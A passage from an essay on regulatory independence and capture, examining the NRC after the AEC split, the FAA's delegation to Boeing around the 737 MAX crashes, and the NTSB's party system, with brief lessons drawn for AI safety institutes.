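By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The 1973 oil embargo led President Richard Nixon to also support a separate regulator, which he hoped would license plants faster. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC's two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion, and the NRC took over regulation.

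The regulatory staff carried on with much the same work. In *The transformation of the NRC*, Geiger (2026) reviewed all 42 people who have served as commissioners and found that four of the first five also had AEC experience. This experience was useful almost immediately. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, started a fire that burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. An agency still hiring its first engineers would have had trouble working out what the fire meant for other plants.

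The act dealt with some of the AEC's weaknesses. It gave the NRC its own research office, so safety experiments no longer competed with a breeder reactor for the same managers' attention. The five commissioners got five-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

But the staff also brought the assumptions that a serious accident would start with the break of a large pipe and that well-designed equipment would contain it. They paid much less attention to small faults and to the people in the control room.

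### What the Three Mile Island inquiries found

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators, confused by their instruments, cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but very little radioactivity escaped.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given safety "primary consideration". One serving NRC commissioner said that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Kemeny's commission also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top", apparently meaning among staff inherited from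 the AEC.

In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during a malfunction similar to the later one at Three Mile Island. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get colleagues to take the matter seriously, then went directly to two of the commissioners and met them a week before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC collected huge amounts of information from plants but had no systematic way of checking it for warnings.

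The NRC's inspections depended heavily on the companies. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Utilities also made the first decision about which parts were "safety-related" and therefore got a full review. The relief valve didn't count because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve didn't count because the relief valve was in front of it.

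Most of this looks more like habit and overwork than capture. The finding that comes closest to capture is that opposition from the industry's trade association delayed a requirement for better instruments for diagnosing accidents, which the NRC had considered as early as 1975. The missing instruments added to the confusion in 1979.

The NRC commissioned a second inquiry from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. In his 1980 report, Rogovin warned that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation "it could happen again" (quoted in Devanney, *TMI Lessons*). The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, then compared eight investigations. According to its report *Three Mile Island* (1980), the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but hadn't thought most of them important. This is the clearest evidence that the inherited staff had the necessary facts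 but discounted them because of their assumptions.

Kemeny and Rogovin both wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, whom they considered poor managers. Carter kept the five-member commission and gave its chairman more authority. A single head might have run the agency better, but a future president would have had to replace only one person.

### Inspectors on site and an industry institute

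The NRC had begun stationing inspectors at some plants before the accident, and afterwards it put at least two at every site. These resident inspectors can walk into the control room unannounced, so they no longer learn about a plant mainly from its paperwork. They also spend years among the people they inspect, which might lead to cultural capture. The NRC limits their time at one plant, normally to seven years.

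The commission also set up an office to study operating experience across all plants, tightened operator training and punished violations more often. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

In December 1979, the utilities created their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of specialists, many on loan from other utilities, to evaluate each plant. It also shares lessons from equipment failures and accredits training programs. Its grades go to chief executives, who dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. The utilities had a strong motive to take part because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

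American reactors ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000. INPO contributed to this improvement, as did better management and NRC rules. But peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the big changes came only after the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. It voluntarily gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency didn't publish them, and a campaign group sued for their release. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, partly because disclosure could stop organizations from volunteering information. Even a regulator with strong legal powers may accept secrecy in exchange for information it wants. An AI institute that depends on voluntary access for nearly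 everything is much less able to refuse such conditions.

### Keeping expertise, and paying for it

The NRC trains its own people. New inspectors take courses and examinations and do supervised work at plants before they can inspect alone, and the agency's training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has full control-room simulators. Many specialists spend most of their careers at the NRC. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, held NRC jobs for more than 20 years and is the first former resident inspector to sit on the commission. Anderson-Samways and colleagues put the NRC at the 88th percentile of federal agencies for expertise, measured by the share of staff with doctorates, but only at the 48th for large fines on powerful companies. Many nuclear operators, however, are not in the stock index they used for the fines measure.

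The agency has also been able to expand when it needed to. Between 2005 and 2010, when utilities were planning a wave of new reactors, its budget rose from $669 million to more than $1 billion and its staff from 3,100 to over 4,000. Cheap natural gas and a recession then made new reactors unattractive, so the wave never came, and the NRC shrank again from 2014. Its proposed budget for fiscal 2027 is $892.3 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. That is about 60 times what the US center for AI testing had in 2026.

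The NRC gets most of its budget from the industry it regulates. A 1990 law required it to collect at least 90% of its budget in fees, chiefly from the companies it licenses. Nobody seems to have shown that this has changed a safety decision. The companies' main complaint is that the fees are too high, which suggests they don't think the fees buy them much influence. Fees were so damaging at the Office of Thrift Supervision because banks could switch to a more lenient regulator. A utility with a commercial reactor can't do that, and Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend.

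Outsiders have influenced the NRC in other ways. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed the way it regulated. Utilities had complained for years that inspectors demanded things the rules didn't require. In an industry-funded survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. But congressional auditors had found in 1997 that the agency was tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new oversight system that grades problems by their importance to safety. The industry praised it, and so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC. The episode is therefore poor evidence of capture by the industry, but it shows that a budget threat can influence the agency.

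A better example comes from Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 warning had gone unheeded. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. NRC managers let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Of the 49 recommendations in the agency's own review, 46 were about enforcing existing rules better, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008). The NRC had been separate from the AEC for 27 years by then, so it is hard to attribute the failure to what it inherited from the AEC.

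### The case that it had become too slow

For over a decade the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has argued that the NRC needs significant reform if nuclear power is to grow. The industry has a stake in reform, but it isn't alone in wanting faster reviews. Congress passed bipartisan laws in 2018 and 2024 to speed up licensing, and researchers at Idaho National Laboratory suggested that some reforms might make reviews twice as fast. Slow reviews can also lead to deaths if they keep coal plants running.

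The 2024 law also changed the agency's purpose. Its new mission statement, adopted in January 2025, commits it to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This will remind some people of the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues think a regulator can acknowledge the benefits of nuclear power without promoting it, which seems right as long as the commissioners remain willing to refuse a license.

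President Donald Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" in executive order 14300 and told it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also called for deadlines on licensing decisions, staff cuts outside reactor licensing and a smaller role for the expert committee whose doubts about Fermi 1 the AEC had overruled. Another order gave the White House power to review the NRC's draft rules, so the agency can no longer show them to the public first.

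Licensing has become faster, but the NRC was already speeding up before the president ordered it to. In November 2024, it approved Kairos Power's Hermes 2, an advanced reactor, ahead of schedule. It also began its technical review of TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming that year, and finished in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. It was the first time a president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner. Hanson said Trump had acted without cause, contrary to the law. The Supreme Court has since affirmed, in Trump v. Slaughter, that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

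Another commissioner resigned that July, and Trump filled the commission again in December. Three of the five members now have experience in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Nieh, for example, has been a vice president at a nuclear utility. That background doesn't show how they will vote, and Nieh knows the agency as well as anyone. Critics worry more about the commissioners' dependence on the president, who could now fire any of them over an unwelcome decision.

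In June 2026, Nieh defended the agency's autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" and that regulators had to act faster to meet rising demand for power (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). An executive at a reactor start-up told an NRC conference that year that working with the agency now "feels like a partnership". At the first of these conferences, in 1989, Victor Stello, the head of the NRC's staff, had told the industry, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." Neither relationship is ideal, because a regulator that distrusts everyone wastes effort on trivial violations, while one that companies see as a partner may be slow to shut a plant.

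More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left in 2025, according to congressional testimony by Commissioner Bradley Crowell. They included the agency's top career manager, its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, puts the net loss at about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Recruitment was already difficult in 2023, so the new administration didn't create the whole problem. In 2024, Congress gave the NRC powers to hire people directly and pay them more. Two years later, the agency had used neither power, and had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people.

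The remaining staff have a heavy workload. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. They asked Nieh for every formal dissent that staff had filed about the changes. The NRC has official procedures for such dissents, which would have helped Rosen and Colmar in 1971. If the agency releases the dissents, outsiders can judge whether its experts think the new rules are safe.

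### How long the independence lasted

No one has yet shown that the new NRC has approved anything dangerous, but a mistake in reactor regulation can take decades to appear. Congress has not repealed the agency's licensing powers or its duty to protect the public. But the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal, which had lasted 50 years, turned out to be weak the first time a president challenged it. Earlier presidents had sometimes demoted a chairman but left the person on the commission, so the protection probably depended more on their restraint than on the wording of the act.

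The NRC also shows that a new statute doesn't make an agency independent in outlook. The staff focused on licensing new plants until the accident at Three Mile Island, four years after the split, shifted their attention to the safety of existing ones. A future president could appoint more cautious commissioners within months, but the agency would need many years to replace the experience it lost in 2025.

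## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has powers that no AI safety institute has. A new airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the agency approves its design, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. But much of the expertise needed to judge that evidence stays with the manufacturers, because the FAA lets their employees carry out most of the checks on its behalf. Under this arrangement, called delegation, flying was very safe for decades. Then two new Boeing airliners crashed within five months because of software that most of the agency's engineers knew little about.

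### Why the agency delegates

In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put air traffic control and safety rules under one new agency. The act also let the agency delegate certification work to private individuals, as its predecessor had done.

The case for delegation is that an engineer who has spent ten years on a flight-control computer knows its weak points better than a visiting official does. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. The practice grew as aircraft became more complex, and by 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites this figure from the Transportation Department's inspector general.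 The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

### From appointed engineers to a company unit

For most of its history, the FAA itself chose the engineers to whom it delegated work. Some were independent consultants, but many were employees of the manufacturer. Each had a contact at the FAA who supervised the delegated work. A former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they stopped making decisions the way the FAA would.

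In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule that let it delegate certification work to a whole company, and the new system was fully in place four years later. Under this system, Boeing picked the members of its own certification unit with little involvement from the FAA. Boeing also paid and supervised them, and its managers handled most of their communication with the agency.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that, in practice, a unit member with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an approved method of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

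The change sensibly aimed to reduce the time FAA specialists spent answering individual engineers' questions. But it also eliminated conversations in which the specialists might have heard about a problem before anyone formally documented it.

The FAA still decided which rules an aircraft had to meet and which checks its own engineers would do. Those checks were supposed to include anything new or critical to safety. The agency also audited the unit, reviewed a sample of its work according to risk, and issued the final certificate for the design. It could remove people who did the delegated work badly, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, an engineer kept the appointment for more than three years after the agency first had concerns.

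### How MCAS became more dangerous

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an update of a 1967 design, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted the MAX to be similar enough to the previous 737 that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the small horizontal wing at the tail to push the nose back down.

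In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that older 737s already had. According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the certification unit agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the House committee that the employees had simply decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes, the name was for internal use.

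The original MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed and could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

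The plane had two sensors for measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's review (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

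### What the agency's engineers did not know

The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. For the MAX as a whole, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

Boeing didn't update its certification plans after the redesign. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing and the group that decided on pilot training learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. The inspector general reported in June 2020 that some of the agency's test pilots and flight-test engineers had known about it, but the information didn't reach the colleagues who needed it.

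People in Boeing's unit had noticed most of what later went wrong. In 2015 one member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 another raised the possibility of repeated activation. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Four members also knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA, and no specific rule required unit members to report it.

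Delegation had therefore put capable people where they were needed, but they reported to Boeing. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already had reason to be concerned, because in a settlement of several enforcement cases that took effect at the start of that year, Boeing had paid $12 million and promised that the unit's two most senior people would not advocate for the company.

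### Too few experts

Judging by staffing figures alone, the FAA seems to have had too few people to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff in the office that oversaw Boeing, against about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing airliner program, some of them new to the work. The inspector general counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers. The FAA also had very few specialists in pilots' interaction with automated systems, which was central to both crashes.

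The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because the office was never meant to repeat everything the unit did. Even so, the review team thought a staff shortage may have limited how many FAA specialists worked on the MAX. The team also believed that the agency's involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, the FAA engineers' union and two other unions had warned that the office concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

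A larger staff of engineers reading the same outdated documents might still have missed the redesign, because they would not have known where to look.

### Dependence on the company for information

There is more direct evidence that the FAA depended too much on what Boeing told it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents, many of them revisions of papers written for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and received it too late to influence the design. The FAA's specialists could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the tail surface.

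AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general similarly concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that weaknesses in those procedures led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing also admitted in January 2021, in an agreement that postponed prosecution for fraud, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

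The FAA could have demanded every document about MCAS, but its staff didn't know Boeing had redesigned the system, so they didn't know to ask. Britain's AI testers have a similar problem with how the models they test were trained.

### Managers who sided with Boeing

The House committee also blamed FAA managers for giving in to Boeing, and called the result regulatory capture. In its best examples, managers overruled the agency's own specialists on the MAX's rudder cable, which the specialists thought fragments from a broken engine could cut, and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. Neither problem caused the crashes, but these cases show deference more clearly than the MCAS case does, because the managers had heard the technical objections and decided against them.

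In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited took the survey, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond.

FAA managers hadn't heard of the MCAS redesign, so deference to Boeing explains little about why the agency approved the new version. Deference may help explain why the agency delegated so much. In 2012 an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee co-chaired a committee whose recommendations led the agency to expand delegation. Bahrami then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning to the FAA as head of aviation safety.

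Deference may also explain what the FAA did after the first crash, when it knew about MCAS. In December 2018, the agency estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had told airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling the fault, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That would have been reasonable if the procedure had reduced the risk enough. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the Ethiopian crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

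### The argument from the accident rate

Defenders of delegation can point out that American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in making aircraft so safe. The team did not recommend abolishing delegation, and thought even extensive delegation was safe with adequate oversight.

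This is a good argument that delegation can work. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to do all the work itself, and it might still know less about each aircraft than the manufacturer. But the accident rate also depends on pilots, controllers and mechanics, so it is an imprecise measure of how well the FAA approves designs. The figures for American airlines also leave out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

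The record is weaker evidence for the company-run units, because many of the airliners that flew safely in the 2010s were approved when the FAA still appointed the engineers individually. The House committee points out that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the newer system and that the FAA had to ground both. But the 787's battery fires killed nobody, and two aircraft from one company can't show how well the system works elsewhere. The committee didn't investigate any other manufacturer's unit.

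### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 with support from both parties. The law kept delegation but tried to fix the weaknesses that the MAX had exposed:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilot, and keep that information up to date.
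- The FAA must approve each new member of a company's certification unit.
- Companies may not interfere with unit members' work, and members may speak directly to FAA staff.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems.

The duty to disclose is probably the most useful of these changes. It would have required Boeing to report the 2016 redesign even if nobody at the FAA had asked. But Boeing still pays and promotes the members of its unit. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish members through pay and layoff decisions.

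The FAA also had to get better at using what it learned. Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found it unclear whether the agency could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

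In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel, known as a door plug, for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. The head of the FAA, Mike Whitaker, told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too heavily on paperwork.

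This was a failure of manufacturing, not design, and it happened after the FAA had taken back some of Boeing's powers. Since 2019 the agency had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself, so a federal official had presumably cleared the Alaska plane. But the final check came after workers had fitted the cabin lining, which hid the missing bolts. A government inspector at that stage had to trust the same records as a Boeing employee, so replacing one with the other achieved little.

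The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July the agency also agreed to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 planes. Boeing had lost that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The decision concerns the final check on each finished plane and doesn't give Boeing new authority to approve designs.

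Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA had done this check in alternate weeks, and their findings had been similar. Comparing their findings is better than relying on Boeing's assurances, although Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching and may have been unusually careful. Bryan Bedford, who now heads the agency, said government inspectors could spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The missing bolts suggest that this could be a better use of their time, provided the FAA keeps enough inspectors in the factories.

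On 20 October 2026 the FAA cleared the largest version of the plane, the MAX 10, for airline service after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The MAX 10 still lacks the modern system for ranking cockpit warnings that every other Boeing airliner family has. The FAA had originally excused the MAX from having this system, partly because of the cost, and the House committee thought it might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. The 2020 law required the system for new approvals after two years. In December 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 10 and the smaller MAX 7, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

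## The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents in the United States, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent others. It can't make safety rules, ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a design, so it is the closest older match to an AI safety institute without regulatory powers. It is also small for its workload. Each year it handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents and about 60 accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. *Fly By*, a piece of student journalism from Indiana University's Arnolt Center, reports that the board has fewer than 100 investigators for the aviation cases. The board handles its workload partly by borrowing experts from the companies whose products and employees it is investigating.

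### Leaving the Department of Transportation

Congress created the board in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. According to AIN's *NTSB marks 50th anniversary* (2017), its first 185 employees came from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau, which had investigated air accidents until then. The NTSB therefore started with experienced staff, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did eight years later.

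The board also had some legal protection from the start. According to an FAA history, the law that created the Department of Transportation made the board's decisions "administratively final", so the transportation secretary could not overrule them. But the board relied on the department for administration, and the department also contained the FAA, whose mistakes the board often had to report. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* describes the early board as a political organization, open to manipulation. Critics in Congress accused the Nixon White House of filling senior staff jobs at the board for political reasons.

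Two accidents showed how little the board could do when the FAA disagreed with it. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots managed to land. The board recommended a safer lock and vents to protect the floor, but the head of the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

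The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the Department of Transportation in April 1975. Congress reasoned that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2003), a briefing for Congress, explains that separation let the board criticize the department's rules and oversight without appearing to have a conflict of interest. The board's five members serve terms of the same length as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with the same limit on party membership, and at least three must have technical qualifications.

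However, separating the board from the department would not have saved the second DC-10. The board had identified the fault and recommended a fix while it was still part of the department, but the FAA could ignore the board's recommendations before 1975 and still can.

### How the party system works

After a major accident, the board sends a team to the scene led by a senior career employee, the investigator-in-charge. That person decides which organizations will become "parties" to the investigation. The FAA takes part in every aviation case by law. The airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions take part only if the board needs their expertise and invites them. The board excludes lawyers, insurers, and anyone representing the victims' families.

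The investigator-in-charge then forms groups to study, for example, the engines, the maintenance records or the crew's performance. A board employee leads each group, and the parties' specialists examine the evidence alongside the board's. Each group meets at the end of the day to compare findings. Before leaving, every member signs the group's notes and can write an objection next to anything in dispute. NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which company participants must sign, prohibits them from withholding any relevant information or taking part in order to prepare for a lawsuit. They also can't tell colleagues outside the investigation what they have learned unless the investigator-in-charge agrees.

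The companies' role ends when the facts have been gathered. Board staff analyze the facts alone and draft the report. A party can submit its own account of the cause, but NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the submission goes into the public file, where reporters and the party's rivals can read it. The five Board members then debate and vote on the draft at a public meeting, where the parties may not communicate with them.

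This arrangement is a more cautious use of industry expertise than the FAA's delegation, because a Boeing engineer in an investigation works under a government employee and only helps establish facts.

Defenders of the party system also point out that the parties watch each other. An airline has reason to suspect the aircraft, the manufacturer has reason to suspect the pilots, and the pilots' union will defend its members. Norman Mineta, who had overseen the board as a congressman, told Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) that any pressure on an investigation in one direction met equal pressure in the other. He could not recall a party ever withholding information. Doug Herlihy, a former board investigator, answered "All the time" when asked about delays, shading and misleading statements by the parties.

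Rivalry between the parties to an investigation protects it only when their interests differ. After a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, the remaining possible causes were the wind and the plane's rudder. Neither Boeing nor United stood to gain from a finding that the rudder was at fault. Parts of the rudder mechanism went missing for months and turned up at a United facility in San Francisco, which the board thought was an honest mistake. But Boeing and United later found another 737 with rudder trouble and told the board only after they'd had a chance to test it.

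An AI safety institute usually has even less help of this kind, because it tests a model with one developer at a time and no competitor is present to point out what the developer has left out. An institute could invite outside specialists to join a test, but the developer would have good commercial reasons to object if they worked for a rival.

### The subpoena behind the cooperation

The board asks for cooperation but can also compel it. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Inspections and autopsies*, its employees can enter an accident site and inspect any related records or facilities. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, though it rarely does so. A company that refuses to help can lose its place in the investigation and its early knowledge of the findings, and may still have to hand over the evidence. An AI developer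 that withdraws from a voluntary testing agreement doesn't have to hand over its model or confidential information.

The board's most embarrassing problem with a party came despite these powers, when Boeing failed to disclose a relevant study during the investigation of TWA Flight 800. The Boeing 747 had exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning units beneath the center fuel tank had heated it enough to produce flammable vapor. Boeing told the board that it had no studies that would settle the matter, but it had one that showed a potential vapor problem on 747s. Salon reports that getting the study released took three years and required the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and congressional auditors, as well as a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed poor communication between its commercial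 and military divisions.

That may be true, and it would be almost as worrying as deliberate concealment. A subpoena is most useful when investigators know or suspect that a document exists. The FAA's engineers had the same difficulty with the 737 MAX.

The system has also produced evidence that was costly for a company to disclose. Boeing's own tests eventually showed that the 737's rudder could jam. The company told the board, and the redesign and refit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, cited this as proof that the system worked. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for victims' families, credited Boeing with "a rare burst of honesty" but thought the public shouldn't have to depend on a defendant's good faith.

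The board can also punish a party without going to court. In June 2024 it found that Boeing had given reporters unpublished information about the Alaska Airlines door plug. Boeing remained a party, but it lost access to the investigation's unpublished findings and the right to question witnesses at the public hearing.

### RAND's study of the board

By the late 1990s the board was struggling with a run of complicated accidents, and the TWA case had drawn attention to its dependence on the parties. Hall commissioned a $400,000 review from RAND, a non-profit research organization. RAND published a summary in 1999 and the full report, *Safety in the Skies*, by Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, in 2000. *Safety in the Skies* used both quantitative and qualitative methods and was the most comprehensive examination of the board in its 30-year history.

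Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, gave Congress early figures in May 1999. Board staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, compared with 42 in the industry. Among the most experienced employees, 40% said they were getting no training. The pay was "not competitive". A survey of overworked staff may exaggerate their hours, but the lack of training is harder to dismiss because aircraft were changing quickly. Investigators who had learned to look for a severed control cable now had to trace faults through software and electrical signals that might leave no physical evidence.

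The training gap also made the conflict of interest worse. According to Elias's summary of the findings, investigators who could not keep up with the technology relied too much on experts from the airlines, manufacturers and pilots' groups, which all had a stake in the result. Lebow and colleagues concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances but could jeopardize an investigation's integrity, or appear to. They recommended keeping it and giving the board other sources of expertise, such as federal laboratories and universities. Flight International reported that the study called the board "insular" for not using these sources more.

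Lebow's team did not want to admit experts hired by the families' lawyers, partly because doing so might set off a rush among lawyers to sign up clients. The objection is reasonable, but excluding these experts left the families with no representative in the investigation, while potential defendants had several.

The board acted on some of this. It had already asked Congress for 100 more employees. At a hearing in July 1999, Senator John McCain praised the staff's work but complained that only 15% of the board members' travel over five years was related to accidents (Senate Commerce Committee's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002)). Congress later funded 25 new positions and proper overtime. In 2003 the board opened its own training academy in Virginia.

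Its dependence on the parties changed less. A Congressional Research Service briefing (2006) still listed the board's heavy reliance on experts with a vested interest as a concern, along with industry lobbying over the wording of findings. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) found progress in the agency's management but said the agency should make better use of the academy. A later audit, reported by HSToday, found that the board still lacked full information about which skills its staff needed and how many people had them. Without that information, an agency can't easily tell when it has become too dependent on a manufacturer.

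### Why anyone listens

The board has no power to enforce its recommendations, so it has to persuade others to follow them. Publishing its evidence helps, because factual reports go into a public docket where an engineer or a lawyer can check whether they support the conclusion. Members who disagree with the majority can publish a dissent. An AI safety institute would find it difficult to copy this in full, since some test results would help an attacker. But the board protects trade secrets and still publishes enough for outsiders to judge its reasoning.

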